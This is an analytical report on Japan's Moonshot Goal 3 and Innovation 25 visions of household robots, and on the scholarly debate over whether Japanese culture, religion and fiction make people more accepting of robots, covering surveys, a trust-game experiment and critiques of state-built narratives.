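# Japan's Moonshot robot goals and the story of humans and robots living together

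## What Moonshot and earlier state plans promise about life with robots

The Moonshot Research and Development Program is a Japanese state programme that funds ambitious research towards long-term goals, most with a deadline of 2050. The Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, which the prime minister chairs, chooses the goals and decides after five years whether each should continue. Each goal has a programme director who supervises project managers, who are researchers funded for at most ten years. The Cabinet Office's slides on the programme, *ムーンショット型研究開発制度* (2026), list ten goals, ranging from a fault-tolerant quantum computer to control over typhoons.

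Expert members of the council proposed the scheme in June 2018, and the council settled its basic design that December. According to *ムーンショット型研究開発６目標決定* (2020), an article on the Japanese news site Kyakkan Nihon, the stated aim was to make Japan once more a scientific nation that the world respects and trusts. On 23 January 2020 the council, chaired by Prime Minister Shinzo Abe, adopted the first six goals. The government planned to spend just over 100 billion yen on them over five years, according to Jiji Press's *Japan Unveils 6 Ambitious Research Goals* (2020).

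Two of the goals concern robots directly. Goal 1 is a society in which people are free from the limits of body, brain, space and time. Its main instrument is the "cybernetic avatar", a robot or on-screen figure that a person operates from a distance, and several people might run many avatars together on one large task. ATR's *Moonshot Goal 1*, a page by a research institute near Kyoto, gives the reason: with too few workers, Japan needs ways for people who are old, raising children or caring for relatives to take part. In Goal 1 a human being stands behind the machine. The robots of Goal 3 are to manage without one. In the official English wording they are AI robots that learn by themselves, adjust to their surroundings, become more intelligent and "act alongside human beings". The Cabinet Office's *Moonshot Goal 3* sets out six targets, in three pairs:

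| Strand | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Life with people | Robots that "behave well with humans under certain conditions" and with which over 90% of people feel comfortable | Robots that people feel comfortable with, that equal or surpass human physical abilities, and that "grow in harmony with human life" |
| Science | A robot system that helps to find principles and solutions for specific problems | A robot system that thinks and acts for itself in search of important scientific principles |
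| Difficult places | Robots that work unattended, under human supervision, in specific circumstances | Robots that judge and act on their own where people can hardly work |

The 90% figure is the only target where the public would decide whether the researchers had succeeded. The education ministry (MEXT), which runs Goal 3 through the Japan Science and Technology Agency (JST), repeated the figure in its *R&D concept* (2020) without defining who the people are, how long they spend with the robot or what anyone would ask them. Toshio Fukuda, the first programme director, gave applicants an example of what might count by 2030 that is a much easier test than sharing a kitchen: a robot that serves customers in a specially prepared shop, and talks and moves without making them uneasy.

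### "Living together" and "acting alongside"

In Japanese, Goal 3 is about robots that *kyōsei* (共生) with people, a word that combines *kyō* ("together") and *sei* ("life" or "living"). Biologists use it for symbiosis, and Japanese officials use it for a society that people with disabilities or foreign residents share with everyone else. The English wording, "act alongside", conveys less, because two labourers can act alongside each other on a building site without living together.

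The translators changed other things too. The Japanese sentence in MEXT's *研究開発構想* (2020), the original of the *R&D concept*, describes robots that learn and act by themselves "through the co-evolution of AI and robots". The official English goal replaces co-evolution with adaptation and growing intelligence. JST's own English pages elsewhere speak of a "human-robot symbiotic society", so the change shouldn't be read as concealment. A cooler word than *kyōsei* was available in Japanese, *kyōzon* (共存, "existing together"), which requires only that neither party drive the other out. The Japan Robot Association (JARA), the manufacturers' body, used it in the subtitle of *ロボット産業ビジョン 2050* (2025), its vision of the industry in 2050. The difference may mean little, because *kyōsei* is so common in Japanese policy that an official may use it out of habit.

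Although the Japanese goal promises a closer relationship with robots than the English one, the Japanese version of the 90% target for 2030 requires less of people. The English target describes people who "feel comfortable" with robots. The Japanese describes people who act together with the robot under certain rules and have no *iwakan* (違和感), the sense that something is off or out of place. A person can have no *iwakan* about a ticket machine without feeling any warmth towards it.

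### Where the family robot came from

The reasoning behind Goal 3 is the work of Working Group 3, a panel that presented its report, the Moonshot International Symposium's *Expanding frontiers through co-evolution of AI and robots* (2019), on 18 December 2019. A council of experts had already drawn up 25 examples of possible goals, and the group took four of them as its starting points:

- full automation of farming, forestry and fisheries by 2040
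- full automation of construction by 2040
- an AI system capable of Nobel-level scientific discovery by 2050
- satellite constellations and space robotics by 2035

Nobody lives with a robot in any of these. The broad area that the experts assigned to the group mentioned the ageing society, so a home robot was within its brief. But the group itself added the companion robot and listed it as the first of three targets, ahead of the science and the heavy work. The group wrote that it wanted goals many people would accept, which may partly explain the choice.

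Its timetable for the companion calls for over 90% of people to feel comfortable with the robot by 2030, a robot that people can trust by 2040, and "a partner AI robot as a true member of the family" by 2050. The group coined the word "famirobo" for the 2050 robot. Elsewhere in the report, the group imagined life partners that grow with a person "from the cradle to the grave" and improve daily life by sharing personal data.

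None of the three targets includes a milestone for elderly care, though one might expect this to be a family robot's main job. The group listed it among the "ripple effects", the benefits that would follow from the main work. Under the companion target, it noted only that robots able to get close to people could also be useful in nursing care. Its more detailed forecasts for care are in the strand on difficult environments, alongside Moon bases and rubble clearing. There the group expected robots to support people at care level 2 by 2030, to look after people at level 5 unattended in hospitals and care facilities by 2040, and to do the same at home by 2050. Level 5 is the highest grade of need in Japan's long-term care insurance.

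To show why robots were needed, the group cited forecasts that Japan would have 101.92 million people in 2050, of whom 38.41 million would be 65 or older. (The English text gives 37.7% as the present share of older people, but these figures show that it is the share in 2050.) The working-age population would fall from 75.06 million to 52.75 million, a drop of about 30%.

As evidence that Japan could meet the need, the group noted that the country ranked third in patent applications covering both AI and robots, behind China and the United States, and third in research papers. The group concluded that Japanese competitiveness was "still high", though it noted that Japan's patent applications had fallen in recent years. It called Japan's position in industrial robots overwhelming but admitted that the country seemed to be behind in AI.

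These figures support the case for the automated farms and building sites with which the group began, but they do not explain why a robot should look like a person or join a family. For that, the group turned to feelings about robots. It wrote that people in Europe and the United States tend to feel "distaste for humanoid robots", so researchers there had done little work on the humanoid body. In Asia, it wrote, there was "not so much distaste", and Japan was developing the humanoid as a robot that "snuggles up to people".

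The remark is only two sentences long, but the plan depends on it. It follows a survey of AI programmes at DARPA, the American defence research agency, and the group judged that these programmes were mainly concerned with cyberspace. If Americans were strong in software but put off by humanoids, then Japan, with excellent industrial robots, weaker AI and no such aversion, could develop humanoids with little American competition. The group cited no evidence for the remark. Its eight references are Japanese policy and technology documents and one American robotics roadmap, and none is a survey of attitudes. The patent ranking offers little support either, since it covers AI and robots of every kind and places the Americans ahead of Japan.

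Researchers within Goal 3 have since been more careful, treating the working group's 2019 assertion as a research question. JST's *一人に一台一生寄り添うスマートロボット* (2025), a progress report on the project to give each person one robot for life, describes regional and cultural differences in acceptance as an international problem. The researchers are studying it through comparative surveys and with partners at Cambridge and Stanford.

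### Innovation 25 and the Inobe family

The Japanese government described a household with a robot in it before Moonshot. In a policy speech, the first Abe government promised Innovation 25, a long-term strategy for growth through innovation up to 2025. Abe put a minister, Sanae Takaichi, in charge and gave her a team in the Cabinet Office, according to the Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet's *What is "Innovation 25"?* Kiyoshi Kurokawa, the cabinet's special adviser on science, chaired the strategy council. It first met on 26 October 2006 and completed its final report on 25 May 2007. The resulting guidelines are dated 1 June 2007.

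The "Innove Family", an imagined Japanese family of 2025 that lives with a robot, appeared in the interim report that the Innovation 25 Strategy Council (2007) issued on 26 February under the English title *Creating the Future, Challenging Unlimited Possibilities*. The name, usually written Inobe, is a pun on *inobēshon*, the Japanese form of "innovation". Kurokawa, who found the report unusual for its kind, describes its order in *Interim report of "Innovation 25"*: a message from Takaichi, a day in the life of the family, his own principles as chairman, and only then the normal report. The anthropologist Jennifer Robertson has read the household as a conservative picture of the family.

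Takaichi and Kurokawa promoted growth. Takaichi wrote in her *Message from Minister Takaichi, Minister of State for Innovation* that innovation would drive the economy even as the population declined. The Prime Minister of Japan and His Cabinet's *11th Meeting of the Innovation 25 Strategy Council* (2007) lists the wider problems that the final report was to address: a shrinking and rapidly ageing population, the spread of information technology, globalisation and energy. In his *Message from Chairperson Kurokawa*, Kurokawa argued for taking a picture of 2025 seriously by looking back twenty years, to a time before mobile phones and the Internet were in general use. He asked his council to work out what society could become by 2025 and what to do now to get there.

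Moonshot's managers call that procedure "backcasting," which means describing the society of 2050 and reasoning back to today's research. Fukuda required applicants to Goal 3 to use it.

Between the two plans, the government adopted a New Robot Strategy in 2015 and Society 5.0 in 2016. The strategy led to more than 30 joint projects with industry. NEDO, the state agency for industrial technology, reviewed the results in its action plan for robotics, *ロボット分野における研究開発と社会実装の大局的なアクションプラン* (2023), and found that the machines had improved but still did not meet the needs of users at worksites. Society 5.0 is the government's vision of a society that joins digital and physical space to solve social problems. In Working Group 3's version, a robot's sensors collect information in physical space, an AI system processes it in cyberspace, and the robot carries out the result, learning as it repeats the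 cycle. When the council reviewed Goal 3 in 2025, Fukuda's slides, *目標3* ("Goal 3", 2025), still presented the goal's "world in which people and robots live together" as part of Society 5.0.

There is also continuity in the people involved. Abe was prime minister both when Kurokawa's council imagined the Inobes and when the science council adopted Goal 3, and Takaichi became prime minister in October 2025. None of this proves that Working Group 3 had the Inobe family in mind. Its members cited Society 5.0 documents but not Innovation 25. The resemblance is in how the plans describe life with robots, though those descriptions also differ.

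| | Innovation 25 (2007) | Goal 3 (as adopted in 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| The robot's place in the home | Part of an ordinary day in a fictional household | A companion that grows with a person; in the working group's plan, a family member by 2050 |
| The problem | How to keep the economy growing with fewer and older people | Too few workers, dangerous work, support for daily life in old age |
| Target year | 2025 | 2050, with first results due in 2030 |
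| Measure of success | An illustrative story, rather than a test | Over 90% of people comfortable with the robot by 2030 |

Both columns include the household and the ageing population, but the deadline is now 25 years later. The last row shows the larger change. Readers in 2007 could find the Inobes' day charming or absurd, but they could hardly say what result would prove the planners wrong. In 2020 the planners set a 90% target that was vague but that researchers could fail to meet. They gave it a deadline and attached it to a programme with a budget and a review after five years.

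The household robot in the Inobes' story had not arrived by 2025, the year in which the story is set. Yasuo Kuniyoshi, who succeeded Fukuda as director of Goal 3, included a market survey in a later set of slides, also titled *目標3* (Kuniyoshi, 2026). The surveyors could not confirm that any humanoid AI robots were made or shipped for household use in 2025, but they found 6,624 humanoids for entertainment, 1,962 for guiding visitors and 1,656 for manufacturing. The figures are based on worldwide shipments, so the absence of confirmed household humanoids is not specific to Japan. They exclude simpler machines that people do keep at home, such as robot vacuum cleaners and robot pets.

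Japan's robot industry had also remained strongest in factory robots. In 2022, Japan held 65.9% of the world market for industrial robots and 11.7% of the market for service robots, including drones, according to *AIロボティクス戦略検討会議 第１回事務局資料* (2026), a briefing by the economy ministry (METI) for its robotics strategy panel.

### The turn to general-purpose humanoids

On 28 November 2025 the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation decided to continue Goal 3 for another five years and rewrote its targets. All three targets for 2050 stayed as they were, including the robot that grows with a person. All three for 2030 went, and the 90% target with them. CSTI's *ムーンショット型研究開発制度５年目評価について* (2025), the council's draft evaluation, shows the old and new versions in parallel columns, and Kuniyoshi's slides confirm the new ones. There are two:

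- By 2030, a prototype of a general-purpose autonomous humanoid that can finish a series of tasks at a particular kind of site, with human help, and that private investors might fund.
- By 2030, the foundations for a humanoid that can cope with any situation.

A footnote lists examples of the sites: factories, hospitals and care facilities, homes, laboratories and disaster areas. The first target still uses the word *iwakan*, but now to describe how smoothly the robot works. The robot must respond to changing conditions "without *iwakan* for practical purposes", and the target no longer measures the share of people who are at ease with it. In its evaluation, the council credited the first five years with real progress, such as trial versions of a humanoid for housework and nursing support that researchers had demonstrated under specific conditions, but it reported no figure for comfort. The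 programme dropped its only public test five years before the result was due and gave the public's role to investors.

The council cited foreign competition as the reason. It wrote that the situation had changed greatly since it set the goal, as companies, above all in the United States and China, had begun to connect generative AI to humanoid bodies and try the machines in factories and warehouses. This fits poorly with the working group's 2019 argument, since American engineers are building humanoids whatever Americans feel about them. But the customers so far are mostly businesses, so the trials provide little evidence about whether American families would want a humanoid at home, and that half of the claim is unaffected. The council's own reason for the human shape was that people designed tools, objects and buildings for human bodies, so a robot with a similar body can use them as they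 are.

Kuniyoshi took over on 1 December 2025 and reopened the competition for projects. He and his reviewers chose 14 of 53 applicants, three of them large projects that combine work on bodies and on intelligence, with 3 billion yen in direct costs over five years. JST's *Moonshot Goal 3* page describes his vision of humanoids that are everywhere in society "as part of the infrastructure", can go wherever an emergency or a staff shortage requires, and can do essentially any task a person can. He considers adaptability the hard part, because today's robots outdo people in narrow areas but need new training or adjustment for each new one.

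Some researchers still describe robots as family members rather than infrastructure. Kuniharu Takei of Hokkaido University, who is developing an electronic skin for robot hands, hopes for humanoids "becoming part of the family". Tetsuya Ogata of Waseda University leads the continuation of the project for one robot per person for life. His more practical milestone for 2030 is a robot that can change an adult's nappy, a job that includes turning, wiping and dressing the person and that care workers badly want help with. In Kuniyoshi's market survey, which relies on commercial forecasts, household humanoids account for 2.9 trillion dollars in 2050, about a third of the expected total and more than any other sector.

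The government's nearer-term plans focus on workplaces. On 26 March 2026 a committee of ministries adopted an AI Robotics Strategy, which it amended on 27 May. The Cabinet Secretariat's official overview, *ＡＩロボティクス戦略* (2026), sets a target of about 10 million AI robots in use in Japan by 2040, along with over 30% of the world market, worth 20 trillion yen. An earlier version of the Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略* also aims for early deployment but sets no target number of robots. The 10 million figure covers more than humanoids. It includes robots for inspection, haulage, cleaning, welding and loading pallets, which the government wants to introduce first because their work requires only simple judgement. Robots that do delicate work with their fingers are to follow from about 2030.

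The Cabinet Secretariat's accompanying list of measures, *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ*, puts the 10 million robots under a heading about making it normal for AI robots to share a workplace. The heading uses the verb *hataraku*, "to work", where Goal 3 uses *kyōsei*. The strategy covers 18 fields, including shipbuilding, farming, hotels, policing, defence, medicine and security services. It also covers nursing care, but not the household.

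## The case that Japanese culture makes living with robots easier

Working Group 3 cited no evidence that people in Asia feel less distaste for humanoids, but many earlier writers had argued that culture makes Japanese people more at ease with robots than Westerners. These writers usually start their case for cultural affinity with religion. They argue that Shinto and Buddhist thought draws no sharp line between persons and things, so a machine that behaves like a living being does not offend anyone's sense of order. They add that comics and cartoons gave several generations friendly robots to imagine living with, and that Westerners have reasons to fear robots that never applied in Japan.

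### Spirits in machines

As Kureha (2021) recounts in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), the anthropologist Tadao Umesao made the religious argument at a conference of industrial designers in Kyoto in 1973. Umesao said that development was destroying the fields and woods where the gods had lived, but that the gods had begun to live in buildings, machines and tools. He pointed to people who hang New Year decorations on their cars or put rice cakes in front of the television. In 1983 Takuji Okuno named this attitude "techno-animism", extending animism, the belief that spirits inhabit natural things, to machines.

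Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made one of the boldest versions of the argument in 2006. In Shinto, *kami*, or sacred spirits and powers, fill the world. Geraci reasoned that robots share in this sanctity, which makes them "natural partners to human beings" (quoted by Gygi in *Robot Companions*). Casper Bruun Jensen and Anders Blok argued in 2013 that Shinto offers a way to rethink how people relate to things. To avoid guessing at what Japanese people privately believe, they looked at "cosmograms", objects and practices that give a whole society a shared picture of its world.

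Naho Kitano based her version of the argument on habits. In *Animism, Rinri, Modernization; the Base of Japanese Robotics*, as summarized by Wright (2021), she argues that a tool acquires its spirit through contact with its owner. Owners traditionally wrote their name and the date of first use on a tool, and people still take broken tools to a temple for ritual burning. In 2005 the company Tmsuk took its robot Kiyomori to a shrine to pray for its success. This may be the most defensible form of the argument, because people who already treat useful objects with respect could extend the habit to robots without believing that robots are alive or have souls.

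The anthropologist Gygi doubts that the religion in these accounts is as old as it seems. Historians know very little about early Shinto. He argues that its image as a gentle worship of nature comes from writers of the 1970s to the 1990s, such as Takeshi Umehara, who were looking for an original Japanese religion and put animism at its centre. He also disputes the examples. Jensen and Blok treat a robot priest at a Yokohama cemetery as part of a Shinto world, but the machine was a Buddhist monk. Its designer and the chapel's curator gave a reporter a more practical explanation, that it never missed an anniversary and its services were free. Geraci himself reports that factories held ceremonies to consecrate their robots in the early 1980s but stopped once robots were common. Gygi calls techno-animism "a belief about belief", meaning an idea of what Japanese people think rather than something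 they have said they believe.

If animism became central to Shinto so recently, it is not part of an unbroken tradition. But an idea that spread in the 1980s could still affect how people treat robots now. Gygi accepts that objects in Japan can come to seem alive, and explains this by what people do to them. For example, Buddhist priests consecrate a statue in a ceremony that opens its eyes. Even then, nobody expects the statue to move. In a story set in 1082, a statue of the Buddha Amida steps down from its altar to walk with the priest Eikan, who is so astonished that he stops. His surprise suggests that he did not think all objects were alive.

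The historian Yulia Frumer objects to the religious argument on different grounds in a study of Gakutensoku, a Japanese humanoid built in 1928, as Brødsgaard (2025) reports in *Imagining New Futures*. Frumer argues that if every object has a spirit, engineers don't need to give a machine a human shape to make it seem familiar. She also found many instances of Japanese people who were terrified of machines before the Second World War. Her first point counts against Working Group 3's view that Japan had an advantage in humanoids in particular, since animism would at most make people comfortable with robots of every shape. Her second point suggests that attitudes to machines can change greatly within a century, whatever the country's religion.

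Kureha, a philosopher at Yamaguchi University, points out that techno-animists conflate believing that a thing has a soul with being friendly towards it. Someone who thumps a faulty television treats it like a living creature, but not kindly. In Japanese folklore, old tools acquire souls and may then curse people. Children in one experiment abused a robot even though they saw it as more like a human than a machine. Kureha grants that there is some evidence for the techno-animists' view on souls. In one survey, Japanese respondents were more likely than British and Irish students to say that lifeless things have life or a spirit, and a comparison with American students had a similar result. But he finds that the evidence is against their view on friendliness.

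He also rejects the idea that Japanese people befriended machines because they had always lived in harmony with nature. Before Japan industrialised, its people cut down so much forest that the country twice faced a timber crisis. The historian Conrad Totman credits the forests' survival of the second crisis to practical limits on felling and to replanting, rather than to love of nature.

Kureha argues that even as a useful fiction, techno-animism offers only an uncertain benefit to a country that is short of workers and needs to accept robots. Writers often explain the smooth arrival of industrial robots in the 1980s by workers' habit of naming them, but lifetime employment may have mattered more, because it meant that robots did not threaten anyone's job. He also warns that if people are encouraged to treat robots like animals, a manufacturer could exploit an owner's affection by claiming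 that the robot has expensive needs. For this reason, British research funders have recommended that it should be clear that a robot is a machine.

Kureha does not think most attachments to robots are harmful. Many people who talk to a robot will say, if asked, that it has no mind, and he compares their behaviour to a game of make-believe. He worries about children and people with dementia, who may be deceived. Since people with dementia are among the most likely users of a care robot, a family robot like the one Working Group 3 imagined would raise this problem often.

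### Friendly robots and Western fears

Joi Ito, then director of the MIT Media Lab, drew on religion, fiction and history in his essay *Why Westerners fear robots and the Japanese do not*. He grew up on Japanese animation and writes that robots have always been part of the Japanese psyche. His example is Astro Boy, the heroic robot child of Osamu Tezuka's comics, whom the city of Niiza entered in its register of residents. Doraemon, a robot cat who lives with a schoolboy's family, is closer to the household robot of Goal 3. Tezuka attributed Japanese attitudes to Buddhism. He said that Japanese people see humans, insects and rocks as one, so robots meet "no resistance, simply quiet acceptance".

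The best evidence for the influence of fiction is that several Japanese roboticists name Astro Boy as the main inspiration for their careers, as Brødsgaard notes. But roboticists are not a representative sample of the public, and Western children had friendly fictional robots too. Ito mentions R2-D2 from *Star Wars* and Rosie, the maid in *The Jetsons*.

Ito's more original suggestion is that Westerners may have carried a fear of slave revolt over to robots. In his account, Judeo-Christian belief sets humans above everything else and allows them to own it, and slavery on an industrial scale left the powerful afraid that the people they had oppressed would overthrow them. Japan had forms of slavery, he says, but never on that scale. His idea fits Karel Čapek's *R.U.R.*, the play that introduced the word "robot", in which manufactured workers rise against their makers. The word comes from the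 Czech for forced labour, although Čapek's country had no part in the plantation slavery that Ito has in mind. Ito is less careful about religion, calling Shinto Japan's official national religion even though the constitution has ruled out a state religion since 1947.

### Culture as material for engineers

The anthropologists Hirofumi Katsuno and Daniel White make a narrower claim than Geraci or Ito, because they study people who build robots rather than the Japanese in general. These engineers care more about a robot's *kokoro* (heart or mind) than about its powers of reasoning. Gray (2026) describes Katsuno and White's work in *Living with Robots, Life with Robots*, a master's thesis at Stanford University. The engineers insist that "they feel that robots feel", and Katsuno and White treat this as a serious idea about relationships rather than naive animism. Their own term is *seimeikan*,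 a sense of life that grows as a person spends time with a robot. They also describe Japanese engineers' emphasis on the heart as a political practice that distinguishes Japan from other countries.

Gray adopts their approach. In spring 2025 she interviewed researchers at Waseda University, company heads and people who live with robots. They often mentioned Shinto, Buddhism or Doraemon to explain their work, and she treats these references as their own way of describing it, not as proof of a single Japanese outlook. She writes that culture "does not determine technological futures" and that people use it to imagine, justify and build them. One chief executive told her that today's AI systems perceive so little of the physical world that they "must be very bored", and argued that engineers have a duty to the beings they make.

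Her most revealing case is Robot Friendly, a volunteer scheme that began in 2020 and gives a blue sticker to shops and cafés that allow customers to bring a robot. Owners wanted to take their robots out but feared other customers would complain. They would not have needed a sticker if Japanese culture had already made everyone comfortable with robots. The scheme's ambassador, an older man in Tokyo, has lived for four years with a LOVOT, a small robot designed for affection, and says he could not live without her. Asked whether she has a heart, he said he feels it, but that a computer created it. He thinks Japanese people may be more ready than others to accept a robot into the family, but he also recalls worrying that he might not be able to go on loving one.

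Gray argues from such cases that much Western discussion is about robots replacing people, while the Japanese projects she studied are based on a vision of symbiosis, in which robots extend what people can do and keep them company. She had worked as a remote robot operator at 1X, a company that builds humanoids for the home, where she says human control was a stopgap until the robots could work on their own. At the DAWN café in Tokyo, by contrast, paralysed people serve customers through robots, and the arrangement exists for the operators' benefit. Goal 1, with its remotely operated avatars, fits this reading well.

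Gray goes further, saying that Moonshot stands out for its concern with how people will live, while other countries justify similar research by competitiveness, productivity or national security. She supports this mainly with the official wording of Goals 1 and 3, and she names no foreign programme in the comparison. The panel that drafted Goal 3 gave much more familiar reasons, chiefly dangerous work and the shortage of workers. In the Moonshot International Symposium report, the panel also expected automated science to make all industries more competitive. It described European and American programmes as focused mainly on "cooperation with people", which is nearly the opposite of Gray's contrast.

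Her reading is still partly right, since the same group also wanted a companion robot. The group combined two visions that Gray separates, with robots replacing workers on farms and building sites and keeping people company at home. In a care home, robots would have to do both, so a resident might get a robot companion in place of a nurse. Gray notes that the official visions largely leave out care workers and the people they look after.

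### Comfort, associations and behaviour

The claim that Japanese people have an affinity for robots could mean that they say they like robots more, that they have warmer automatic associations with robots, or that they treat machines better. Researchers have measured all three, with different results.

Most have asked people directly. Kureha reviews several such comparisons:

- Bartneck and colleagues surveyed people in seven countries online in 2007. Americans were the most positive, and the Japanese were less positive than the researchers had expected.
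- Nomura and colleagues compared students in Japan, South Korea and the United States in 2008. The Japanese students had weaker images of robots than the others, both good and bad.
- Haring and colleagues compared Japanese and European students in 2014. Both groups were similarly positive, though the Japanese had a stronger preference for humanoids.

The American result is hard to reconcile with Ito's theory, since the United States is the obvious example of a country shaped by both Christianity and mass slavery. However, Vasudevan (2008) complained in *A Cross-Cultural Comparison of Attitudes toward Robots* that early surveys tended to recruit people who had already sought out robots.

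*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, 2025) describes a later review of 50 studies that also went against the affinity claim. The review found that people in Japan and South Korea encounter robots more often than people in countries such as the United States, Australia and France, but view them less positively, possibly because they have a more realistic idea of what robots can do. Individual studies have found differences in attitudes between Japan and the West, but these do not consistently favour Japan. The conclusion that no quantitative study has shown a significant difference, for which Brødsgaard cites a 2022 overview by Osamu Sakura, is therefore too strong.

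The results on humanoids, the subject of Working Group 3's remark, are more favourable to the claim but still mixed. A 2015 comparison with Britain supported Haring's finding that Japanese people like humanoids more than Europeans do, but in 2017 Kamide and Arai found that Americans felt more comfortable with humanoids than Japanese people did. Kureha suggests that Christianity might explain some of the European dislike, but that explanation would also have to fit the American result.

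People may also answer questionnaires the way they think they ought to. For this reason, MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania*, added an implicit association test for staff at one Japanese and one American university. People taking the test sort words and pictures as fast as they can, and researchers infer from their speed which ideas they associate. The Japanese staff had far more experience of robots and were more positive about them on the questionnaires. But the two groups had similar results on the implicit test. Both had more pleasant associations with humans than with robots, and both linked weapons more strongly with robots, although the Americans had said that people were the greater threat.

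MacDorman and colleagues suspected that some participants wanted to seem fonder of robots than they were. Kureha observes that, if so, the higher Japanese questionnaire scores might reflect stronger social pressure to approve of robots. He adds that university staff do not represent a nation and that psychologists dispute how much these tests measure. The study is also old, and few researchers followed its example. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents* (2022), Diana, Kawahara and colleagues noted that earlier work had relied almost exclusively on questionnaires.

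The best evidence for a real difference comes from behaviour. Karpus and colleagues recruited 600 people in Japan through an online labour market in 2021 and compared them with 604 Americans from an earlier experiment. Each person played one game for real money, once, against either another person or an AI agent. In the Trust game, the first player can stop at once, which gives both players 30 points, or trust the second. The second player can then share, so that both get 70, or take 100 and leave the first with nothing. In the other game, the Prisoner's Dilemma, both choose at the same time, and each has a temptation to cheat a partner who cooperates. The researchers set the AI agent to cooperate as often as human players had. The shares of people who cooperated were:

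| | Japan, human partner | Japan, AI partner | US, human partner | US, AI partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust game, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

People in both countries expected AI agents to cooperate about as often as humans, and second players in the Trust game already knew that their partner had trusted them, so fear of being cheated does not explain why Americans took advantage of the AI agents. On a scale from 0 to 6, Japanese players who had exploited a cooperative AI agent reported an average guilt of 2.5, compared with 0.7 for Americans. The Japanese felt about as bad as when they had exploited a person. Karpus and colleagues suggest that if people behave the same way on the road, driverless taxis may catch on in Tokyo before New York.

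The researchers overstate their findings when they describe this exploitation as absent in Japan. Across both games, 61% of the relevant Japanese players cooperated with an AI agent and 69% with a human. The gap was not statistically significant, but the researchers calculated that their experiment had only a 23% chance of detecting a gap of that size. The evidence for a difference between countries is stronger. In the Trust game, the gap in cooperation with human and AI partners was significantly smaller in Japan than in the United States. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was in the same direction but could easily have been due to chance.

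It is also unclear whether culture, in the sense Geraci or Ito had in mind, explains the result. Karpus and colleagues use "culture" to mean only the country where someone lives. They found no systematic difference between more and less religious players, which counts a little against the Shinto explanation, though many Japanese people follow religious customs without calling themselves religious. The researchers suggest that Japanese players may worry more about their reputation, even in front of a machine, or may be quicker to imagine a person who gains or loses by the machine's score. The games had no such person and the AI agent had no body, whereas a robot in the home would have a body and a manufacturer, and would stay for years.

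## The case that the state and its engineers built the story

Several anthropologists and historians think the argument from culture reverses cause and effect. In their account, the government, manufacturers and engineers wanted people to accept robots, so they presented robots as a natural part of Japanese life. Some of these critics add that the plans are socially conservative, because machines would let Japan avoid changing how it treats women and foreigners.

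### The family of the future

Jennifer Robertson, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, made this argument most fully in her book *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (2017). In a 2010 article for The American Interest, she described several years of fieldwork. She talked to roboticists, officials, company managers and consumers, visited laboratories, and read government data and popular books about household robots.

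Her main example is the Inobe family of Innovation 25, which she discusses in the Society for East Asian Anthropology's *Looking Ahead by Going Back* (2018). The Inobes are a traditional stem family, or *ie*, in which a married couple live with their children and parents under a male head. A humanoid housekeeper and other robots take over chores, childcare and care of the old from the wife, who is based at home. Robertson infers that the planners expected women with such help to marry more readily, have more children and live with their in-laws. A wife could even keep her career by telecommuting, and her husband would not have to do more housework.

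Robertson therefore thinks "Renovation 25" would be a more accurate title, in a passage quoted in *Robo Sapiens Japanicus* (Métraux, 2019), a review with the same title as her book. She calls advanced technology in the service of traditional values "retro-tech". In *The Making of National Robot History in Japan* (2018), the historian of technology Mateja Kovacic notes that Abe's cabinet explained "innovation" as "renovation" and "renewal". This is weak support for Robertson's reading, since a government can want to renew an economy without wanting to restore the patriarchal family. Robertson also infers the planners' motives. She calls the assumption about women "implicit", and the plan's stated aim was growth.

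She finds the same conservatism in the robots' bodies. Most roboticists are men who take it for granted that women belong at home and men in public life, she told her fellow anthropologist Daniel White in an interview, and they design their robots accordingly. One of her examples is HRP-4C, a female humanoid that Japan's national research institute AIST unveiled in 2009. Its designers based its dimensions on average figures for young Japanese women and blended its face from photographs of five employees. But at 43 kilograms, including the battery, it weighs about ten kilograms less than the average Japanese woman. (Engineers have other reasons to keep a walking robot light.)

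Robertson sees the same pattern in the United States. An American team introduced Jibo as "the first family robot" in 2014, and its advertisements showed it in the homes of well-off white families. She concludes that robots in both countries reflect the values of the states and companies that fund them. The comparison broadens her argument but weakens the link to Abe. If an American company had the same idea without a government plan like Innovation 25, ordinary marketing may explain much of the family robot's appeal.

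Reviewers have mostly praised the book, though some find its argument loose. Borthwick (2020), in another review titled *Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, finds it hardly surprising that government publications reflect dominant ideologies. He thinks the more provocative idea, that talk of innovation helps reinforce reactionary values, is underdeveloped. He counts only two sustained pieces of ethnography, Robertson's trial of a robotic exoskeleton and her visit to a prototype "Robot City", and complains that she treats Abe as if he were the whole state. Wenger (2021), in *Review of Robo Sapiens Japanicus*, wanted more engagement with other scholars of gender and disability. Kovacic (2018), in *An Anthropology of the Japanese Robot*, is more persuaded, and considers it firmly demonstrated that robots are reviving imperial-era models of family and society. But most of Robertson's evidence is about what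 planners and designers imagined, and it shows much less about how household robots affect a marriage in practice.

### Robots and foreigners

Robertson also compares how Japan welcomes robots with how it treats foreign residents. Only Japanese nationals can have a *koseki*, the register that records a household's births and marriages. In 2010 Paro, a therapy robot in the form of a baby seal, received one that named its inventor, Takanori Shibata, as its father. *UAA's Cyber-Ethics Conference brings robots home* (McCoy, 2016) reports a talk in Alaska in which Robertson compared this with the case of a man who could not claim Japanese citizenship despite his marriage. She said that Paro's *koseki* showed robots had "an avenue to citizenship".

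It is doubtful that Paro's *koseki* (family register) gave it any legal rights. Selma Šabanović, who did fieldwork in Paro's laboratory, writes in *Inventing Japan's 'robotics culture'* (2014) that each seal comes with a birth certificate "styled after" a family register. Robertson herself calls the *koseki* "gimmicky", and neither she nor Šabanović reports any legal right that Paro gained from its papers. The city of Niiza also registered Astro Boy, a fictional character. The comparison between Paro and foreign spouses works better as a point about symbols, since officials were happy to pretend that a machine was Japanese while people who had married into Japanese families could not get the same document.

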